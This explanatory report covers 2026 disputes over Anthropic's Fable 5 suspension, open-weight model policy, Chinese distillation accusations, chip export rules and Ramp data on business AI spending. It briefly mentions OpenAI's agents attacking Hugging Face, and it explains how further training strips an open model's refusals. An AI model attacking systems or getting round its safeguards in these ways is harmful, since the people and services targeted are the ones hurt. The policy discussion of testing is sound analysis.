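Anthropic's first account was somewhat more reassuring than its later one. On 12 June, the company described the findings as a few minor, known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could do the same. Dozens of security specialists who signed an open letter also said that other models could replicate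 the research. Their agreement is good evidence for Anthropic's view, though they also wanted the model back.

Another explanation is political. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) claimed that the administration had kept the models offline because Anthropic had asked a security expert whom officials considered a "radical Democrat" to review the weakness. The Axios report that Techdirt quotes says only that the choice of expert "added fuel to the fire", and it places that choice after Anthropic had publicly dismissed Amazon's findings. The choice may have made the dispute harder to settle, but it probably didn't cause the order.

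Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the order, Anthropic had some warning its customers did not have.

### What customers lost, and the return of access

The suspension interrupted security work that had just begun. Earlier in June, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and many were using it to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the order reduced the already short time left to build such defences. She added that a nationality rule would divide technology companies' teams, since many of their engineers and researchers are not US citizens.

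On Sunday 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" and created uncertainty in the market. Most customers lost time and quality but still had access to AI, because they could go back to Opus 4.8 or use another company's model.

Subscribers also lost about ten of the 14 days during which Anthropic had planned to include Fable in their plans at no extra cost. That period was due to end on 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge separately for the model. When Fable returned, Anthropic included it again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance, and later extended the period to 12 July.

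On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also caught more harmless coding requests, so customers got back a more restricted product. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported complaints that even basic biology questions were blocked.

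The settlement also gave the government a larger role in future releases, which made a voluntary system look much like licensing. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with government testers. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

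### Whether developers can rely on a platform

The suspension caused far more lost work than the hidden limit. The limit affected about three requests in 10,000 for a few days at most, while the suspension stopped every request for about 19 days. But the limit is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's integrity, because the company chose it and concealed its use. Anthropic did not choose the suspension, and told customers about it the same day.

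Developers whose products have stopped working care less about who was to blame. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and former leader of the Google Brain team, argued that platforms succeed when people see them as stable and reliable. He thought Anthropic's sudden rule changes, including the one on data retention, had made developers question whether to depend on any single closed provider. The government's order then showed other countries that Washington could cut off their access too. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected foreign customers to look at alternatives, including open-weight models.

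Ng thought the limits on hacking and biological weapons were well justified, but not the limit on AI research. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, and noted that Anthropic itself had benefited from research that Google published freely. The comparison is persuasive as an argument about competition, but it doesn't address Anthropic's safety argument, since an ordinary programming tool does not speed up the development of potentially dangerous AI. Ng also has a potential conflict of interest, because he sits on the board of Amazon, whose researchers wrote the report that led to the directive.

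Developers can plan around a strict rule, such as a ban on biology questions, if it is clear and stays the same, but not around a permissive rule that may change overnight. No provider can responsibly promise never to change its safeguards, because someone may discover a dangerous weakness that needs fixing the same day. But a provider can promise to give notice of changes that are not urgent, and to tell users whenever a safeguard changes an answer. Anthropic could have told users about changed answers from the start. It could also have announced the retention rule some weeks before the launch, to give companies' lawyers time to study it.

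Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but asked that it do so only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The hidden limit would not have counted as transparent.

Switching to another American company would still have left customers exposed to government action, since OpenAI also had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Developers can reduce the harm from a withdrawal by building products that work with several companies' models and testing the substitutes in advance. This takes extra work even if no company or government ever withdraws a model again, and the substitute may be worse.

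## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

AI companies had already argued about open-weight models in 2024, over a California bill called SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill would not have prohibited open releases, but Meta warned that liability for what other people did with a model would discourage companies from releasing weights. Google also opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Anthropic, though cautious in its support, had therefore disagreed with its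 main rivals two years before the dispute over Chinese models.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. According to Lawfare, the model ranked third on one independent index of ability, second on another and first in a ranking for building web pages. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best closed models, but Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* noted that it cost far less than models of similar ability.

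On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several measures in 2025:

- They could add Chinese AI labs to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would in effect cut off American access without a licence.
- They could let US companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
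- They could use powers meant to protect domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models.
- They could publish a warning about Chinese labs to discourage companies from using their technology.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four. By July, some of those officials had left, and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in Kimi K3. One of Axios's sources expected slow pressure through government purchasing rules and public campaigns rather than an outright ban.

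The economic reasons for alarm were better supported than the security ones. British and American government testers reported on 23 July that Kimi K3's hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). But *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, so if the gap stayed the same, an open model would match Mythos 5's hacking ability between October 2026 and January 2027.

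The administration tried to distinguish open models from theft. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) had reported a similar accusation from the White House in April.

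Mike Masnick (2026), founder of the technology blog Techdirt, doubted that Moonshot could have distilled Fable in time. Because of the June suspension, Fable had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time, but it would have had little time to train on them and test the result. Distilling Fable could therefore have improved Kimi K3 only at a late stage, though Moonshot had access to earlier American models for much longer.

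### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Anthropic stressed that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published. OpenAI, which has released an open model itself, described open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that it did not describe in detail. OpenAI also warned about distillation. Brockman told reporters that he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration.

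David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, was not convinced, and wrote on 19 July that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies came forward with an idea for banning open-source models. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

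However, in an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an expert said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general, and that the discussions were about Chinese ones. Both accounts could be true if the labs asked for action against Chinese companies and some of their allies went further. The distinction matters less commercially than in principle, because most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese and banning them would have removed much of the open competition.

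### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The other original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity, both backers of the super PAC network Leading the Future, also signed.

The signatories argued that open weights let organisations use AI without paying frontier prices for every task, increase competition, and give customers control over their data. They conceded that the original developer cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer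 missed. They added that closed models also carry risks, because they can be stolen and may fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

The letter contained few specific requests and did not mention China. The signatories wanted the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models", but did not define "premature". They called distillation a widely used technique and wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful efforts to copy closed models.

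They also did not mention mandatory testing. They supported rigorous evaluation but wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That phrase is hard to reconcile with a government power to block a model before release, since such a power is meant to be used before anyone has been harmed. A company that signed the letter could still support mandatory testing, but only if it read the phrase loosely.

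Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first, but they joined over the weekend, as did Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). Masnick thought the two labs reconsidered because their absence had become the story. Amazon signed within days, although the head of its cloud business, Matt Garman, said that parts of the letter needed "further definition over time", according to Capital Brief. By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories. They included OpenCode and OpenClaw, whose users Anthropic had cut off from its subscriptions earlier in the year, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces.

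| Company | SB 1047 in 2024 | The July 2026 letter | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support after amendments | Did not sign | All closed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed over the first weekend | Leading models closed, some others open |
| Google | Opposed | Signed over the first weekend | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta | Opposed | Original signatory | Llama open, Muse Spark closed |

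### Amodei's answer

Amodei published Anthropic's answer on 27 July, the day Moonshot had promised to release the weights. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and argued that one would fail to address the real dangers. His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger didn't depend on whether the government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

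Amodei's second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would behave dangerously. Open models might be riskier than closed ones here. But a ban on their use by American businesses would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should refuse to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling and other workarounds. China makes too few chips of its own, he argued, to overtake American models without them.
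- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips.
- It should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He also supported its approach to distillation, which he said was the same as his own. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending a population against it would take years.

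Masnick replied that people had made the same argument against open-source software, where openness had helped programmers find and repair flaws faster. His comparison works better for hacking than for biology, because a software company can send a repair to its customers within a day, but nobody can distribute a new vaccine that fast. The software developer Xe Iaso gave a useful example from cybersecurity in favour of openness. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face needed to discuss the attack with an AI model. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, pointed out that a closed model's filters might block such a discussion, whereas people who run a model themselves decide what it may discuss.

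Iaso also thought the chip controls would backfire by pushing China to stop relying on Western technology. Iaso wrote that Huawei's chips were within 60% of Nvidia's in early 2025 and that China mainly needed to learn to make its own high-speed memory. Even if Iaso is right, the controls could slow Chinese developers for some years, which may be enough for Amodei, who expects AI to advance very quickly.

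### The charge that testing is a ban

Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic had not explicitly asked for a ban, but argued that its proposals would have the same effect. Iaso called mandatory safety testing "functionally a ban" and predicted that having officials review models before release would keep progress inside large companies. Masnick thought legally required testing could become a box-ticking exercise that only the largest companies could afford. In *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, published in *The American Conservative*, Bokhari (2026) wrote that testing and action against distillation "could significantly restrict" open models.

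Masnick also saw the proposal to crack down on distillation as a sign of commercial motives. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. But Amodei proposed it mainly to address his first fear, about the power of the Chinese state, and testing models before release would not affect a model that China kept for its army. Masnick is right that Anthropic would benefit commercially, but wrong that the measure has no other purpose.

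Iaso complained that Anthropic had been vague about what testing would involve. The July post was vague, but Anthropic had given more detail elsewhere. In an essay on 10 June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for giving the government legal power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* adds that third parties would run the tests and that Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

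### Testing a capable open model

A hypothetical case shows where the critics are right. An American startup has spent $100 million training a model almost as capable as the best closed ones, and wants to publish the weights. The law requires an independent laboratory to test whether the model could help with hacking or biological weapons, or escape human control. The government can block the release if the model fails.

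The laboratory first tests the model as the startup plans to release it. The model refuses to answer 980 of 1,000 dangerous biology questions. That would be encouraging for a closed model, because the company could add filters to catch some of the other 20, watch for people who keep trying, and close their accounts.

The result means much less for an open model, because anyone with the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. The laboratory therefore has to do the same and test it again. If the altered model gives useful answers to 700 of the 1,000 questions, the startup's safeguards have only hidden the danger. The test has to measure what the model knows and can do without its safeguards, because the developer cannot rely on them after release.

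| What the tests find | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks dangerous abilities | Allowed | Allowed |
| It has them, but safeguards contain them | Allowed | Blocked, unless the safeguards survive modification |
| It has them, and safeguards fail | Blocked | Blocked |

The startup is in the middle row. It could give up the open release and sell access to the model through an API, or it could retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge. Amodei cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which could let a developer keep such knowledge in separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the release. If this works, the startup can publish a slightly weaker model. Otherwise, the law has prohibited this open release, even though its text treats open and closed models alike.

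The cost of the tests would also be harder on the startup than on a large closed lab. A $3 million bill would be 3% of what the startup spent on training, while Anthropic earned that much in less than half an hour in the third quarter of 2026. A closed lab can raise its prices to cover the tests, but the startup will find this harder because other hosting firms can offer the same model without having paid for its tests. A government could avoid much of the problem by paying for the tests itself or charging developers according to revenue. Delay is less of a disadvantage than cost if closed models have to wait just as long.

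The law can do little to control the model after its release. Someone may train it further to make it better at hacking. The law could require a new test for any major modification, but the people most likely to misuse the model would ignore that requirement. Testing every six months would help with a closed model, because its maker can withdraw it or add safeguards. If a later test found a new danger in the startup's model, the government could order American hosting firms to stop offering it, but everyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them.

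The accusation that Amodei wanted a ban is therefore wrong for most open models, but may be right for the most capable ones. Iaso uses a 35-billion-parameter model to summarise chat messages at home, which is well within the range that Amodei wanted to exempt. But once closed models have dangerous abilities, the leading open ones would probably reach the middle row of the table a few months later, and each new one would need safeguards that nobody can remove. Whether that would be a bad outcome depends on how dangerous the models are, and Amodei wanted to settle this with tests rather than assumptions on either side.

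The United States can't stop Chinese developers such as Moonshot from publishing weights in China. Just Security's article proposed allowing models into the American market only if they passed the tests. That would keep law-abiding American businesses from using an untested Kimi model, but Amodei had called this kind of restriction useless against attackers. He accepted that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons because it was also at risk. Until China cooperated, mandatory testing would restrict American open-weight developers more than Chinese ones.

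### Anthropic's defence in August

Sacks made this last objection in August. He wrote that a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American state agencies that license drivers and register cars) would create long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". He also argued that frontier AI was too powerful to centralise. The exchange followed a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that an Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". No one has produced evidence for Baker's claim.

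Amodei replied on X that Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or applied only to the most advanced models. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks. He also argued that open models only partly reduce the concentration of economic power, because training and running them still requires a lot of computing power.

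The exemptions address much of the objection about cost, but they are hard to reconcile with the demand to test every sufficiently capable model. Exempting small companies would allow one of them to release a dangerous model without a test, while exempting only less capable models would still leave the startup in the example paying for tests. Anthropic could support public funding for the tests, which would lower companies' costs without letting dangerous models go untested.

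Kahn thought Sacks had offered a false choice between regulation and competition. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000, even if large chains find the rules easier to follow. This is a counterexample to the claim that any regulation leads to monopoly. It is less helpful on open weights, because a restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, while the developer of an open model may have no way to meet the standard. The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a middle position, agreeing that Anthropic had not called for a ban and saying that rules should focus on capability and enforceable controls rather than on openness alone.

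Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and did not think marketing would solve it. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Bokhari thought Anthropic was making the problem worse, because its stance on open models would confirm the suspicion that Silicon Valley's elite wanted to monopolise advanced technology.

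Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is fair evidence of consistency, because it had warned about open models for years and signing would have been an easy way to end the criticism. The refusal is weaker evidence about motive, because the company's principles and commercial interests both favored it. Constantin accused Anthropic of a different inconsistency, saying it had made the letter's argument on its own behalf when the government suspended Fable in June. But even then, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, which is close to what it proposed for open models in July.

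### What the signatories stood to gain

The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase its sales. When Axios asked about Chinese models, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang replied that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to a second Just Security article. Nvidia also stood to lose exports under Amodei's chip controls.

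Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and can earn money from any popular open model, whoever trained it. Hugging Face depends on a steady supply of open releases. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, many of which save money by using open models. Meta's interests have been more mixed since it released Muse Spark as a closed model, but cheap open models still weaken rivals that sell access to their own models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told The New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". He thought it was mostly about money and market power.

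Google's and OpenAI's decisions to sign are harder to explain, since open models compete with the closed ones they sell. According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, Google executives feared that OpenAI and Anthropic might persuade the White House to entrench their lead. Google also sells cloud computing, so open models bring it business as well as competition. OpenAI has no hosting business of that size. But signing restricted it little, because the letter did not commit any company to release a model or oppose a particular law. OpenAI could sign and still support sanctions on Chinese companies for unlawful distillation.

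OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence that it had changed its mind. Its requests in private meetings would be better evidence, but outsiders can't see those. Another better test would be whether it later published the weights of a model near the frontier. Anthropic faced most of the criticism, even though the Times reported that OpenAI had lobbied for similar restrictions. Axios suggested this was partly because Anthropic was more willing to be confrontational.

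Anthropic was less isolated on its broader concerns than on the letter. On 28 July it joined more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies in a petition asking the government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Some employees of the letter's signatories evidently shared Anthropic's fears about the speed of development, whatever their views on open weights.

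### Government action from August to December

The administration backed away from a ban. According to The Decoder, senior officials had debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After the industry's protests, they turned to making American models more competitive. The letter probably contributed, but industry officials also doubted that the government would take tough measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September.

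On 4 August, the White House gave AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which excluded American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that it covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, probably including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open models might be reviewed later if their abilities improved sharply. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly ruled out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) also reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders could not check the details.

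Anthropic and the other closed labs were now under pressure to submit their models for testing, while open developers were exempt. If Anthropic had hoped to use testing to burden its open competitors, the opposite happened. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, thought the exemption might help Chinese developers too.

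The government did less to promote American open models. In August it published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission restricted nobody, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of making American open models more competitive.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse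 China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. This makes distillation attractive and hard to distinguish from a large customer's ordinary use. The claim about 18 models fits the timing better than the earlier focus on Fable alone, since Moonshot would not have had to do everything in 18 days.

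The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate practice, and they recommended sharing information rather than banning distillation. Critics found the accusation awkward coming from American companies that had trained on other people's work without permission. Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That history weakens Anthropic's complaint about theft, but it doesn't affect whether distillation helps China's government catch up.

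The administration took firmer action on chips. In November the Commerce Department published a rule to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by renting chips in other countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with parent companies there. It also requires licences for many exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared buyers might divert chips. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

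This was close to the first of Amodei's three measures, because he had asked the government to stop such workarounds. It affects open-weight models indirectly, since Chinese developers may find it harder to train the next Kimi model, but anyone can keep using the weights they already have. Khawam (2026) had argued in September, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls could still reduce the risks if the government applied them at the right points. Chips are one such point, because a developer needs them to train a model before releasing its weights.

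Businesses that depended on open models were still not confident that they would keep access to them. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lowered the cost of AI across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

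## Whether developers and companies switched suppliers

On 29 July 2026, Santiago Valdarrama, who teaches machine learning, cancelled his Claude plan over Anthropic's lobbying, though he praised Claude in the post announcing his decision. Two days earlier, Amodei had denied that the company wanted to ban open-weight models.

His case shows that a developer can think highly of a company's ability and still leave because he doubts its integrity. It doesn't show how many others did the same, since people who kept their plans had no reason to post about it. A $200-a-month plan also brings in only $2,400 a year, while *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over twelve months. The commercial effect of the disputes therefore depends mostly on what companies did.

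### Founders' complaints and Figma

In the same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that startup founders, software executives and AI researchers increasingly distrusted Anthropic and had moved spending to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), an e-commerce newsletter's summary of the report, traces much of the distrust to April, when Anthropic launched Claude Design. The product competes with Figma, a design-software company that was Anthropic's partner. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, soon told an audience that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid in their communications". Other founders concluded that Anthropic might try to take their customers next. The hidden limit on Fable 5 in June added to the resentment.

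Field accused Anthropic of lacking integrity, though he had an interest in the matter as a new competitor. The other founders instead fear that their supplier could become a rival. Even an honest supplier can do that, so they have good reason to keep another one ready even if they believe everything Anthropic tells them. The models they moved to also cost far less, so some may have switched mainly to save money.

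Fable's withdrawal in June gave customers another reason to consider other suppliers. In The Information's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, developers and executives said they had lost access to closed models such as Fable after building apps on them. Few probably lost much finished work, because Fable had been available for only three days, but they had more reason to worry about future withdrawals. Open-weight models offer some protection, since the government can do little to stop a company from using them unless that company does business with the government.

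Coinbase, the only customer named in The Information's account, emphasised cost. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange, said that experimenting with open models from Z.ai and Moonshot had kept its AI spending flat while its usage rose.

Interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is, and journalists writing about a backlash look for customers with complaints. On the day Valdarrama cancelled, Axios reported that Anthropic's business customers "keep paying premium prices" despite anger over cost and restrictions.

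### How many businesses paid each company

The best public data series on business customers comes from Ramp, which provides company cards and software for paying bills. Each month its AI Index estimates the share of American businesses that paid each AI supplier, using payments by more than 70,000 Ramp customers. The sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large corporations that manage their spending through other providers. Ramp also sells tools for controlling costs, so it benefits from attention to what companies spend on AI.

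Anthropic gained business customers quickly in early 2026. Ramp reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 19.5% of businesses paid Anthropic in January and 35.9% paid OpenAI. By April, Anthropic led 34.4% to 32.3%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). The Pentagon dispute came between those months and may have helped Anthropic. But the share of businesses paying Anthropic had already risen from about 4% to 19.5% in the year to January, so the dispute did not start the trend.

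Ramp then changed its method and expanded its sample, which raised both companies' shares. The table uses only the new method. The figures come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (May), *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (June), *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (July), *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (August) and Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (October). OpenAI's July figure comes from 方 (2026), *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*. The April and September figures are approximate because they are the May and October figures minus the changes reported for those months.

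| Month (2026) | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI | Anthropic's lead (points) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 38.5% | 39.6% | −1.1 | Claude Design launched |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 | – |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 | Fable 5's hidden limit and withdrawal |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 | Dispute over open-weight models |
| August | 43.8% | – | – | – |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 | Anthropic dropped its data-retention rule |
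| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 | – |

These figures show no mass departure of customers from Anthropic after July. A larger share of businesses paid Anthropic in October than in any earlier month, and its lead over OpenAI was wider than in July. September came closest to a reversal, with OpenAI gaining at least half a point while Anthropic's share was flat, but changes this small may partly reflect rounding or later revisions.

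Growth in the share of businesses paying Anthropic slowed from 5.0 points in the three months to July to 1.3 points in the three months to October. If the share had kept rising by 1.1 points a month, as it did in July, it would have reached 46.8% in October, 2 points above the actual figure. That gap is about 1,400 businesses in a sample of 70,000. The disputes probably do not explain all of it, because fewer businesses were starting to pay for AI of any kind. The share paying any AI supplier was nearly 56% in July (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*) and 55.9% in September.

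Ramp's adoption shares have two weaknesses as a test of switching. They are net figures, so new customers can hide departures. They also count a company that moves nine-tenths of its work elsewhere but keeps one Claude subscription. This is a serious limitation because so many companies pay more than one supplier. In October, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, so the minimum share that paid both Anthropic and OpenAI was:

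44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

At least half of the businesses that paid for AI were therefore customers of both companies, and could shift work from one to the other without being counted as a lost customer by either.

### Spending and the share of work

Spending data give some support to the claim that Anthropic lost ground. In August, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, found that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter, although Ramp would not release the amounts. In October, businesses' spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If those rates continued for a year, spending would grow about 28% at OpenAI and 6% at Anthropic.

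Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reports that Kharazian attributed OpenAI's recovery to its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which developers were increasingly choosing. Kharazian thought Fable 5 had disappointed because of its price and data-retention requirements. In July, Fable accounted for 6% of the tokens Ramp's customers bought but 11.4% of their spending, while Sol accounted for 25% and 23% respectively. The average Fable token therefore cost about twice as much as the average Sol token, which could explain much of the difference in use without any distrust.

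To estimate the use of open-weight models, Ramp looks at payments to model-serving platforms, which give customers access to hundreds of models. In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. But 93.2% of those businesses also paid Anthropic, and 96.4% paid Anthropic, OpenAI or both. So about 0.4% of all businesses that paid for AI (5.8% × 6.8%) used a platform without paying Anthropic directly. The platforms' customers spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for the typical business. Ramp concluded that cheaper models may let these companies do more with AI without replacing closed models. The figures predate the July dispute but cover the month of Fable's withdrawal.

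Usage of cheaper models has grown faster than usage of frontier models. In a September analysis that used data from OpenRouter, Goldman Sachs estimated that total demand for tokens had risen about 18-fold since December, while demand for the most profitable frontier models had grown half as fast, according to *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. If "half as fast" means half the percentage increase, frontier models handled about nine and a half times as many tokens as in December, but their share of all tokens fell by almost half. Developers thus gave much of their new work to cheaper models while also using frontier models far more. Some of the cheaper models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the shift is not simply from closed models to open ones.

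### Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

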